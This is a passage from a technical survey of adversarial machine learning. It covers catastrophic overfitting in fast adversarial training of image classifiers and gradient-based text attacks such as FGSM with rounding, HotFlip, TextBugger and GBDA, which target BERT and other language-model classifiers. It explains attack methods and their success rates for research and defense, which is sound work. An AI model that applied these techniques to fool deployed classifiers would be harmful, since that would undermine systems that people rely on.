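after each batch. While the current weights w collapsed, a network with the averaged weights w̄ kept a PGD-10 accuracy of 44% to 46%, and its cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. To see these results, Pan first had to recompute the stored statistics in the network's normalisation layers, since the averaged network otherwise did no better than chance.

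Pan attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss. To test this, Pan moved the weights in a straight line from w̄ to w and measured the network along the way. With w taken from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. The training loss thus has almost no slope to keep the weights in the robust region or bring them back. In Pan's explanation, random variation between batches moves the weights out of that region, and averaging cancels much of that variation.

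The average is stable partly because it lags behind the current weights. With a factor of 0.9995, the latest 100 batches contribute only about 5% of w̄. Pan examined 11 CIFAR-10 runs of various methods in which the current weights had collapsed. In four, the average also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs later; in the other seven, it did not collapse before training ended. In nine such runs on CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, the average always collapsed.

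The argument that averaging cancels the drift also assumes that the drift has no preferred direction. Pan acknowledges that this assumption fails for plain FGSM training, the method used for the detailed measurements. In that case the average moves along with the weights, and resetting the weights to the average does not save the run.

Resetting worked better with a different single-step method, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed. Pan then reset the weights to their average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best value. None of four runs collapsed, and the mean AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%. Four runs are weak evidence of reliability, though, since Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

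### Abnormal examples and the size of the step

In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) look for the cause in the training examples. They call an example abnormal if the FGSM step lowers its loss instead of raising it. This can happen when the step overshoots a peak, as with the earlier loss that changes by δ − 5δ².

In random-start FGSM training at ε = 16/255, a few abnormal examples appeared well before the collapse. Their number was 19 times higher in the epoch of the collapse and 66 times higher in the next one. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 batches. Lin and colleagues propose that distortion of the loss surface produces abnormal examples, and that training on them distorts the surface further. When they left the abnormal examples out of training, the collapse was delayed but not prevented.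 Training on them therefore seems to speed up the collapse, but something else must start it.

Teymourian and colleagues attribute the distortion to the fixed step size. They attacked a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of other sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, although a smaller step should be easier to withstand. The network had adapted to the points the training attack reached but remained vulnerable at nearby points.

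Their method, SORA, adjusts the step to the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and g′ the gradient after a step of size α in the direction sign(g). The slope of the loss in this direction is ‖g‖₁ at the start and sign(g)·g′ at the end. If the slope changes at a constant rate, it reaches zero at

α* = α / (1 − sign(g)·g′ / ‖g‖₁)

For the loss δ − 5δ², the slope is 1 at the start and −2 after a step of 0.3, which gives α* = 0.3/3 = 0.1, exactly where the loss peaks. Training already needs a backward pass at both points, so the estimate adds almost no computation. SORA averages the estimate over recent batches, replaces the α in the numerator with a constant and applies the result to the next batch. It then draws the step for each pixel at random between 0 and α*, so the network can't adapt to one step size.

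On PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.89% for the method that Lin and colleagues designed to suppress abnormal examples. On CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark, SORA used the largest permitted step for almost all of training, so that benchmark may be too easy to show which single-step methods are reliable.

### The backdoor account

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a network by adding a pattern, called a trigger, to some of its training images. The network behaves normally until the trigger appears. Zhao and colleagues argue that catastrophic overfitting is a weak form of backdoor. The FGSM perturbations contain a faint pattern for each class, and the network learns to recognise the pattern through a separate internal pathway. As in label leaking, the network gets the correct label from the perturbation.

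To test this, they added a penalty for perturbations that resemble the average perturbation of their class. At ε = 16/255, random-start FGSM training ended with a PGD-10 accuracy of 0.00% without the penalty and 33.99% with it. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few weights far from the average size in their layer. Penalising these outliers also prevented the collapse and gave a final PGD-10 accuracy of 36.21%. Retraining a collapsed network on unaltered images for one epoch restored its ability to learn robustly, just as such retraining might remove a backdoor, but they report that the collapse tends to recur.

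Zhao and colleagues also observed that the FGSM perturbations of a healthy network formed separate groups by class, whereas those of a collapsed network overlapped almost completely. This fits the account less well, because if the network relied on a pattern for each class, we might expect the classes to differ more after the collapse. They reply that the class pattern is only a small part of the perturbation.

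The success of their penalties doesn't prove their explanation, because methods based on other explanations also work. In their own comparison at 16/255, ZeroGrad, which ignores the smallest gradient entries, stayed stable in all three runs. So did NuAT, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images.

The accounts agree that the FGSM step stops finding inputs with high loss, but they differ about where the damage is. If a few outlying weights form the separate pathway, restoring a small part of the network might repair it. Pan tried something similar, resetting the most-changed fifth of the network's weight arrays to their earlier values. PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, which suggests the damage is widespread. But Pan used plain FGSM at 8/255 and restored whole arrays, while Zhao and colleagues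 used a random start at 16/255 and looked at individual weights. Running both tests on the same collapsed network would be more informative.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results for single-step methods are hard to compare because researchers use different networks, training schedules and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained each for 100 epochs at the same settings, without extra data, and repeated every run with three random seeds. Both CIFAR benchmarks used a ResNet-18. Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, used a close relative of it. The table gives average AutoAttack accuracy and, for CIFAR-10, training time:

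| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 33 | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 32 | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 49 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 116 | 21.44% | 17.04% |
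| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 117 | 26.90% | 19.77% |

LIET tries to prevent the collapse by removing label information from training, another connection to label leaking. Pan and Yao helped create both LIET and the benchmark, but they have released their code and results for others to check.

On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM, LIET and NuAT all beat the first PGD row by more than three percentage points, but the comparison is unfair to PGD. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD training both with and without it, so the first PGD row evidently lacks the averaging that the single-step methods have. Averaging raises PGD's accuracy by 6.2 points and takes hardly any time.

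The fair baseline for LIET is PGD with weight averaging. Compared with it, LIET is 0.5 points less robust on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points less robust on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet, but training on CIFAR-10 takes 43 minutes instead of 117. NuAT is slightly more robust than LIET on CIFAR-10 but fails badly on the two harder datasets. N-FGSM is faster than both LIET and NuAT but about two to three points less robust on CIFAR-10.

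Plain FGSM training scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10 in this table, although Pan found that it collapses about a fifth of the way through the same training schedule. The score is this high because Pan and Yao measured PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and used the best weights for the final test. For plain FGSM, those weights come from before the collapse. The averaging also helps somewhat by delaying the collapse. The score is close to the 38.86% that Wong and colleagues obtained by stopping early. Keeping the weights from the end of training instead could give a network with almost no robustness.

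Checkpoint selection is a useful remedy that takes little compute, but it depends on PGD-10 detecting the collapse. On CIFAR-10, ELLE, a method that penalises curvature in the loss, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points. Under AutoAttack, it averaged 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give these AutoAttack figures, so in one run the checkpoint selected using PGD-10 had probably already collapsed.

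## Applying the step to word vectors and rounding to the nearest word

An attacker can set each pixel of an image separately, but can change a text only by choosing other words, and each word brings its whole embedding with it. Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, proposed the most direct way to apply FGSM to text despite this:

1. Look up the embedding eᵢ of each word.
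2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss with respect to that embedding and move to vᵢ = eᵢ + ε sign(gᵢ).
3. Find the word whose embedding is nearest to vᵢ and put it in place of the original word.

They tested this framework on film reviews and two sets of Reuters news stories, and reported that it produced high-quality adversarial texts that differed from the originals by only a few words. Two days after posting the paper, they withdrew it because it "lacks some crucial details" and said they planned to submit a full version later. Other researchers used the method as a baseline, and their tests are better evidence of how well it works.

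A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose each embedding has two numbers. The text contains the word "good", at (0, 0), and the vocabulary also has "decent" at (−0.1, −0.6) and "poor" at (0.9, 0.3). The gradient of the loss at "good" is (3, −0.4), so FGSM moves in the direction (1, −1). The table gives the straight-line distance from the new point to each word.

| ε | New point | To "good" | To "decent" | To "poor" | Word after rounding |
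|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.86 | good |
| 0.4 | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.86 | decent |

With ε = 0.2, rounding returns the original word, "good", so the attack has no effect. With ε = 0.4, it returns "decent". Before rounding, the step had a first-order gain of 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.36. But moving from "good" to "decent" gives a first-order change of 3 × (−0.1) + (−0.4) × (−0.6) = −0.06, so the loss falls slightly. Replacing "good" with "poor" would have given a gain of 2.58. Rounding does not select "poor" because it uses only distance, not the gradient. Later attacks rank candidate words by their first-order gain, called the swap score.

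### Pixel values form a grid

Pixel values are discrete too. An 8-bit image can store only the brightness levels 0/255, 1/255, 2/255 and so on up to 1. If ε is k/255 for a whole number k, an FGSM step moves every pixel by exactly k levels, to another valid level. Clipping also gives a valid level, either 0 or 1. The linear maximiser over the continuous cube is therefore an image that a computer can store without rounding.

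Rounding has little effect at other radii. For ε = 0.1, which is 25.5 levels, the attacker can round each pixel half a level back towards its original value, which shortens the step by about 2%. Rounding would cancel the attack only if ε were less than half a level, or about 0.002.

The FGSM step works on images because each pixel can take any level regardless of the other pixels, so every combination of levels is a valid image. The coordinates of a token's embedding can't vary independently like this. BERT-tiny, a small language model, has 30,522 tokens with embeddings of 128 numbers each. The cube around one embedding has 2¹²⁸ corners, about 3 × 10³⁸, and FGSM moves to one of them, where there is no reason to expect another token's embedding.

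### Steps too short to change a word

Rounding always undoes a step that is shorter than half the distance to the nearest other word. To prove this, let e be the original embedding, D the distance from e to the nearest other embedding, and δ a perturbation with ‖δ‖ < D/2. For any other embedding u, the triangle inequality gives

‖u − (e + δ)‖ ≥ ‖u − e‖ − ‖δ‖ ≥ D − ‖δ‖ > D/2 > ‖δ‖

The distance from e + δ to e is ‖δ‖, so the perturbed vector is closer to e than to u. The proof works for any norm if we use the same one to measure the step, compare the words and round. In the max norm, an FGSM step has size ε, so it can't change a word unless ε is at least D/2.

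*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures D in the max norm for every token of BERT-tiny. The last column of the table gives half of each of the paper's figures, which is the radius below which rounding returns the original token.

| Position among the 30,522 tokens | Distance to nearest other token | Half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.030 | 0.015 |
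| 10th percentile | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| 25th percentile | 0.093 | 0.047 |
| Median | 0.106 | 0.053 |
| 75th percentile | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| 90th percentile | 0.134 | 0.067 |

Below ε = 0.015, FGSM can't change any token in any text. Below 0.053, it can change at most half of the tokens in the vocabulary. These percentiles count every token once, so they don't measure how many words of an ordinary sentence could change at a given radius, because common words may be more or less isolated than rare ones.

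Zhang and colleagues made these measurements to put their own radii in context. They study whether a model's internal behaviour stays the same when its embeddings change slightly, and mostly use radii of 0.001 to 0.002. They point out that the closest pair of tokens is 0.030 apart, which is 30 times their smaller radius. Rounding to a different token requires moving at least half that distance, which is still 15 times the smaller radius. A perturbation set of radius 0.002 around a sentence therefore contains infinitely many lists of vectors but only one real text of that length, the original. Zhang and colleagues certify that BERT-tiny's output is stable at this radius for 95 of 100 film-review sentences, but the result doesn't cover replacing even one word. They acknowledge this limit and say that their target is continuous perturbations.

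Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, tested the rounding on Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights. They perturbed the embeddings of texts from six tasks, including emotion recognition, news classification and summarisation, and then looked up the nearest token to each perturbed vector by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. No token changed in any task, and even in the closest case the original token's similarity was 0.07 higher than the next candidate's.

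This test used a normalised gradient step with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 for the whole text, so it isn't an exact test of FGSM, but it does show how a perturbation can be too small to change the text. Such perturbations can still affect the model. In a separate test, PGD on the embeddings lowered the average task score of one of Liu and colleagues' baseline models from 53.15 to 32.34. But someone who can only submit text to the model can't enter the perturbed vectors.

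### Steps long enough to change many words

The obvious response is to increase ε until the words change. How far this has to go depends on the direction of the step. If we round by straight-line distance, the perturbed vector e + δ is closer to another word u than to e exactly when

δ · (u − e) > ½ ‖u − e‖₂²

A step straight toward u meets this condition if it is longer than half the distance from e to u. The FGSM step points toward a corner of the cube, and its signs are generally unrelated to the direction of u. In that case, the dot product sign(g) · (u − e) is typically about as large as ‖u − e‖₂ and is equally likely to be positive or negative. When it is positive, the condition requires ε to be about half of ‖u − e‖₂. With d coordinates, the FGSM step has a straight-line length of ε√d, so it must be about √d times as long as a step directly toward u. For embeddings of 300 numbers,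 a common size, √d is about 17.

A large vocabulary makes this problem less severe, because a few of its words will happen to lie closer to the direction of the step. But the perturbed vector is often no longer near the original word by the time it rounds to a different one, and the replacement may be unrelated to the original.

The sign discards the size of the gradient, so the embedding of "the" moves as far as that of the adjective that decides a review. This makes FGSM effective on images, where thousands of faint changes add up. In text, a radius large enough to replace the important words may also replace many others. For BERT-tiny, this would probably happen over a narrow range of ε, because the 10th and 90th percentiles of its distances differ by less than a factor of two. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the outcome as "word-salad"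 and attributes it to the assumption that all tokens are equally vulnerable.

In an early example, *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to a short description of a Suzuki motorcycle, using a model that reads single characters. The model had correctly assigned the description to "Means of Transportation", one of 14 classes, but changed its answer to "Company" after the attack. The attack also garbled the text, which now began "bgaaeaTheaSuzukicDR-Z400aisaaadualepurposec".

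This model represents each character by a list of zeros with a single 1, rather than by a learned embedding. Any two characters are therefore at a distance of 1 in the max norm, and no step below 0.5 can turn one letter into another. The letters of the original words survived, and almost all the damage was in the spaces, which became letters between a and g. We would expect this pattern if the model encodes a space as all zeros. The sign step would then raise many entries to the same value ε, and a program that selects the largest entry would pick the first of these in alphabetical order.

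Liang and colleagues next tried changing only the characters with the largest gradients. The result was still full of obvious errors, such as "purboce matorcycle". They then used the gradient only to find the phrases that mattered most to the classifier, and chose the edits, such as a common misspelling or an added sentence, by other means.

### Attack success and readability, 2018 to 2020

Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) compared FGSM plus rounding with their own attack, TextBugger, and a random baseline on two collections of film reviews. The IMDB reviews average 216 words and the Rotten Tomatoes reviews 32. TextBugger ranks the words by their gradients and changes them one at a time until the classifier gives a wrong answer. For each word, it tries a few small edits, such as adding a space, swapping two letters or substituting a similar word, and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's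 confidence most. The baseline changes a random 10% of the words.

| Classifier | Reviews | Random: success | FGSM: success | FGSM: words changed | TextBugger: success | TextBugger: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Rotten Tomatoes | 2.1% | 32.4% | 4.3% | 92.7% | 6.1% |
| Logistic regression | IMDB | 2.7% | 41.1% | 8.7% | 95.2% | 4.9% |
| Convolutional | Rotten Tomatoes | 1.5% | 25.7% | 7.5% | 85.1% | 9.8% |
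| Convolutional | IMDB | 1.3% | 36.2% | 10.6% | 90.5% | 4.2% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | Rotten Tomatoes | 1.8% | 25.0% | 6.6% | 80.2% | 10.2% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | IMDB | 0.8% | 31.5% | 9.0% | 86.7% | 6.9% |

In every row, FGSM succeeded more than 13 times as often as random changes while altering a similar or smaller share of the words. The gradient therefore still carries useful information after rounding. But FGSM failed on most reviews, and TextBugger succeeded two to three times as often. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization* (2018) similarly describes attacks through the embedding layer in general as efficient but hampered by a "poor success rate".

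The comparison isn't entirely fair to FGSM. TextBugger can misspell a word so that the classifier no longer recognises it, whereas rounding can return only words from the vocabulary. But TextBugger had to keep the altered review above a threshold of similarity to the original. Li and colleagues did not assess the text quality of the FGSM examples, because too few of the attacks had succeeded. FGSM changed only a small share of the words, so it need not replace them all, but the resulting text may still not have made sense.

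Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that an adversarial text must fool the classifier, stay similar to the original, read naturally and keep its original label. To compare attacks fairly, they adjusted each attack's strength until all of them lowered the classifier's accuracy to roughly the same level, then measured the quality of the texts. Their version of the sign attack took five steps rather than one. The table shows results for a recurrent classifier that correctly classified 96.8% of unaltered Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens.

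| Attack | Accuracy left | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps and rounding, weak | 93.0% | 34.6 | 17 | −25.9 |
| Sign steps and rounding, medium | 88.7% | 15.4 | −13 | −28.9 |
| Sign steps and rounding, strong | 72.7% | 2.7 | −34 | −34.5 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −8 | −20.7 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84 | −2.9 |

Word overlap is the BLEU score, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share. Similarity of meaning is 100 times the cosine between the two texts' vectors, which a separate sentence model computes. Fluency compares the probabilities a language model assigns to the altered and original texts. An unaltered text would score 100 for overlap, 100 for meaning and 0 for fluency. Xu and colleagues computed overlap and fluency only for texts that fooled the classifier, because failed attacks that change nothing would otherwise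 get perfect scores.

Even the weak sign attack, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than four percentage points, left little of the original wording in its successful examples. The strong setting left almost none. TextFooler, which needs no gradients and accepts only substitutes that pass several similarity tests, reduced accuracy about as much while keeping the texts close to the originals.

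TYC, an attack by Tsai and colleagues, helps separate two causes of the nonsense. It also perturbs embeddings and rounds them to the nearest words, but then makes the replacements one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words. At a similar accuracy, the overlap rose from 2.7 to 41.2, so changing too many words at once explains much of the damage. But the score for meaning was still slightly negative, so the nearest words are often poor substitutes even when the attack uses fewer of them.

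Using the gradient itself instead of its sign might also help, because words with small gradients then hardly move, but the results were mixed. On a convolutional classifier, the raw gradient produced an overlap of 89.0 at 93.4% accuracy, compared with 65.9 at 92.3% for the sign. But its overlap fell to 20.6 when Xu and colleagues strengthened the attack to lower accuracy to 82.6%. On the recurrent classifier in the table, the raw gradient was no better than the sign even at the weakest setting.

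These quality scores come from other models and can be wrong. Xu and colleagues first tried to measure fluency with a version of the language model BERT trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but they replaced it because it rated incoherent text from the raw-gradient attack as very acceptable. They also asked people to rate texts, but only from TYC, TextFooler and HotFlip (a gradient-based swap attack), so no human ratings support the sign attack's poor scores. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't affect the ranking. All of these tests used small classifiers that predate large language models, and their exact success rates may not apply to current systems.

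### Near in vectors, far in meaning

Even with a better way to find a valid word, the method would still rely on nearby vectors belonging to words with similar meanings, as nearby pixel values belong to similar shades. Li and colleagues found that this can fail in word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors, where "better" can be the nearest neighbour of "worst". Models of this kind learn a word's vector from the words around it, and opposites often appear around the same words. If rounding replaces "worst" with "better" in a film review and the classifier switches from negative to positive, the classifier may well be right about the new text. Such a replacement falls outside any reasonable perturbation set, as replacing a picture of a 3 with a picture of an 8 would, and should not count as a successful attack.

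Words that look almost the same to a reader can also have vectors that are far apart. One of the edits in a successful TextBugger example changed "no" to "No". A reader would hardly notice the capital letter, but Li and colleagues found that it affected the prediction. They suspect that the two forms have different vectors because the embedding model treated them as separate words. If so, a small radius around "no" could exclude "No" while including words that change the meaning of the sentence.

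The Word Mover's Distance, which Gong and colleagues used to measure the quality of their texts, has the same weakness. It is the smallest total distance that the word vectors of one text have to travel to match those of another. If the vectors for "better" and "worst" are close together, replacing one word with the other adds little to this distance, and the altered review would score as nearly identical to the original.

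### No faint change to a word

Some later work avoids rounding. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (2024) trains three networks together: an encoder that turns a text into a vector z, a decoder that turns z back into text, and a classifier that works from z. The attack takes one FGSM step on z and decodes the result. The decoder always produces real tokens, so the attack doesn't need to search for the nearest word. But limiting the change in each coordinate of z to ε doesn't limit how many words change, and the training objective doesn't require the new text to keep the original's label.

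Even with a perfect decoder and vectors that matched meaning exactly, the smallest edit to a text would still replace, add or remove a whole symbol. Changing one word in a 32-word review visibly alters about 3% of the text. An attacker can't change every word by 1%, the way FGSM spreads small changes across the pixels of an image. Changing one word may also change the correct answer. Xu and colleagues point out that adding "not" can reverse the sentiment of a sentence, and replacing "good" with "tolerable" may too, whereas a faint perturbation is unlikely to make people see a gibbon in a picture of a panda. A radius in embedding space doesn't separate these edits from harmless ones, so a perturbation set for text needs explicit rules for which replacements are allowed, such as a list of synonyms for each word.

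## Using the gradient to choose a word or character swap

The rounding attack uses the gradient to find a point, then looks for a word nearby. An attacker can instead use the gradient to rank real words. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) did this in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, with a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative.

The attack changes one word at a time. It computes how the classifier's output changes with each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding and keeps only the signs. It then searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding, minus the original's, best matches those signs in the direction that makes the current class less likely. If the predicted class stays the same after the replacement, the attack moves on to another word.

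The classifier was a recurrent network that labelled all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly, but only 78.21% of the test reviews. The attack changed the predicted label of every training review. This success rate means little by itself, because the algorithm sets no limit on the number of replacements. The average number of replacements, 9.18 in reviews of about 71 words, is more informative.

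In one example, the attack replaced the first word of "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" with "Excellent". A reader would still understand the sentence as negative, so the classifier's new answer is a mistake, but the sentence is no longer grammatical. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, submitted the same pair of sentences to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service, and its answer also changed from negative to positive. They criticise the attack for randomly choosing which words to replace, which makes grammatical errors very likely. Papernot's team left grammar and meaning to future work.

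### The swap score

Matching signs ignores how large the gradient entries are and how far the new word lies from the old one. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, use both. Replacing a token with embedding v_old by one with embedding v_new is a perturbation δ = v_new − v_old of that embedding. Putting it into the first-order approximation gives the swap score:

change in loss ≈ g · (v_new − v_old)

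where g is the gradient at v_old. For example, suppose the original word is at (0, 0), the gradient there is (1, −0.5), and there are two candidates. A sign step of 0.5 leads to (0.5, −0.5).

| Word | Distance from (0.5, −0.5) | Signs that match the gradient | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, (0, 0) | 0.71 | – | 0 |
| First candidate, (1, 0.2) | 0.86 | 1 of 2 | 0.9 |
| Second candidate, (0.2, 1) | 1.53 | 1 of 2 | −0.3 |

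Rounding the result of the sign step returns the original word, so the step doesn't change the text. Sign matching can't separate the two candidates either. The swap score is 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9 for the first candidate and 1 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3 for the second, so the attacker chooses the first. This choice maximises the linear approximation of the loss over the words on the list, just as the FGSM point maximises it over a cube.

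Ebrahimi and colleagues write the score in a different form. They represent each character by a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 at the character's place in the alphabet. Swapping character a for character b subtracts 1 at place a and adds 1 at place b, so the estimated change is

∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

The two forms agree because a model turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by selecting the matching row of a table, so ∂L/∂x_b equals g · v_b by the chain rule. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020) describes a third version, which multiplies the length of the gradient by the distance from the old word to the new one along the gradient's direction. This product is also the swap score, by the definition of the dot product.

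The score takes little compute. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position, and multiplying these gradients by the embedding table scores every possible swap. For a text of 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522, that is 976,672 swaps. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) uses such a matrix multiplication to find swaps that lower the loss rather than raise it, as a way to protect personal data.

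### Beam search and the results of HotFlip

One swap is often not enough to change a classifier's prediction. A greedy attack makes the highest-scoring swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats. HotFlip uses a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step. It scores a sequence of swaps by adding up the scores of the individual swaps, each computed on the text that already contains the earlier ones. A first swap with a slightly lower score can therefore be chosen if it leads to better swaps later.

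With a beam of b texts and r swaps, the search takes on the order of br forward and backward passes. Testing every swap on the model would multiply the number of passes by the length of the text times the size of the alphabet, which is 14,000 for a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols.

HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. It treats an insertion as a swap at one position followed by more swaps as the remaining letters of the word shift to the right. It divides the estimate for N swaps by √(2N), the length of the combined change vector, so that long edits don't score higher merely because they change more characters.

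Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a character-level classifier that sorts news stories into four topics. They used a beam of 10 and let the attack change up to 10% of the characters, but only where the result was not a word in the vocabulary, which makes an edit less likely to turn one real word into another. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.9. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's answer from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

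The edits affected people much less. Crowd workers who labelled the stories had a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered versions, so most of the edits preserved the correct label.

The attack was far less successful on words. The target was a convolutional classifier of film-review sentences, and a swap had to meet several conditions:

- The embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity above 0.8.
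- Both words were the same part of speech.
- Neither a common function word nor another form of the same word was involved.

With one or two swaps, this method produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the correctly classified sentences. In some of them, the attack replaced a positive word in a negative review with a stronger one, such as "good" with "terrific" in a sentence that calls a film obtuse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method is unsuitable for large experiments on words. The strict conditions and the limit of two swaps contributed to the low figure, as did the score used to choose swaps.

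An attacker can also change a word's vector more easily in a character model. A word model looks up a fixed vector for each known word, whereas a character model computes one for any string, including a misspelling. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words to the new vector were "moral" and "coral", and "local" was not among the closest five.

### Long moves and interacting swaps

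The swap score is a linear approximation, so its error grows with the length of the move. Swaps are long moves, and an attacker can't shorten one to make the estimate more accurate, because there is no token between the original and its replacement.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the loss changes by v₁ − 0.5v₂ − 1.5v₁² at the point (v₁, v₂). The gradient at the original word is still (1, −0.5), so the scores remain 0.9 and −0.3. But the first candidate actually changes the loss by 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, and the second by −0.3 − 0.06 = −0.36. Both swaps lower the loss, and the one with the higher score lowers it more.

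Adding the scores of individual swaps doesn't reliably predict their combined effect. In the sentence "The film is truly good", replacing "truly" with "hardly" makes the sentence negative, and so does replacing "good" with "bad". Making both replacements gives "hardly bad", which is mildly positive again. These swaps change the true label, so they would not be fair attacks, but swaps that preserve the label can interact in the same way.

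HotFlip's beam search reduces this problem by recomputing the gradient after every swap. To save time in adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead computed the gradient once and made all the top-scoring swaps together. Training on these examples reduced the success rate of the full beam-search attack from 98.16% to 69.32%. The researchers attribute much of the remaining weakness to training with an attack weaker than beam search.

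*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports a proof by Lei and colleagues that greedy search, which chooses swaps one at a time, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible result for convolutional and recurrent text classifiers. Such guarantees normally assume that each choice uses the true effect of a swap, which a first-order score only estimates.

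Later attacks therefore use the score to shortlist candidates, then run the model on each one. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) calls the first-order approximation imperfect and tests the 50 best-scoring tokens at each position. In the example with the curved loss, two forward passes would show that neither swap is worth making.

### Optimising a distribution over tokens

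*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack called GBDA. It gives every token in the vocabulary an adjustable probability at each position in the text, then uses gradient descent to shift these probabilities towards texts that fool the classifier.

A table Θ holds one number for each position i and token j. The attack draws random noise uᵢⱼ and computes the weights

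πᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((Θᵢₖ + uᵢₖ)/T)

At each position, the classifier receives the average of all token embeddings under these weights. The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. As T approaches 0, nearly all the weight falls on one token, so the average approaches that token's embedding. Because the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, each token gets the largest weight with the probability that Θ assigns to it.

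The swap score, g · (v_new − v_old), is also the rate at which the loss changes when GBDA moves a little weight from the old token to a new one. GBDA can therefore take small steps and recompute this rate as the weights change, instead of using one estimate for the whole distance between two words.

Its objective also penalises improbable wording, measured with a language model, and changes in meaning. After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws up to 100 real texts from the distribution and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong. Testing real texts matters because an average of embeddings may fool the classifier even when none of the sampled texts does.

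On news stories, GBDA cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 94.2% to 2.5% (the starting accuracy is 95.1% in the detailed results). Gradients can therefore be very effective on text, even though a single sign step followed by rounding is not. The table compares GBDA with three attacks that don't need gradients. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose replacements. Similarity is again the cosine between the two texts' vectors, but this time it isn't multiplied by 100.

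| Attack | What it uses from the BERT classifier | Accuracy left | Average queries | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, optimised on BERT | weights | 2.5% | – | 0.82 |
| GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | predicted class | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | class scores | 10.6% | 213 | 0.63 |
| TextFooler | class scores | 12.6% | 357 | 0.57 |
| BAE | class scores | 13.0% | 419 | 0.75 |

The attack in the first row has an advantage over the others because it uses the classifier's weights. For the second row, Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on a different model, GPT-2, and tried up to 1,000 samples on BERT. GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack then shrinks to 1.8 percentage points, although it still needs half as many queries and uses only the predicted class.

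Some of the attack's successes may also have changed the correct answer. In one example, the first sentence sets limits for pesticide concentrations, and the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from it. The attack changed the second sentence from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is at least defensible for the new sentence.

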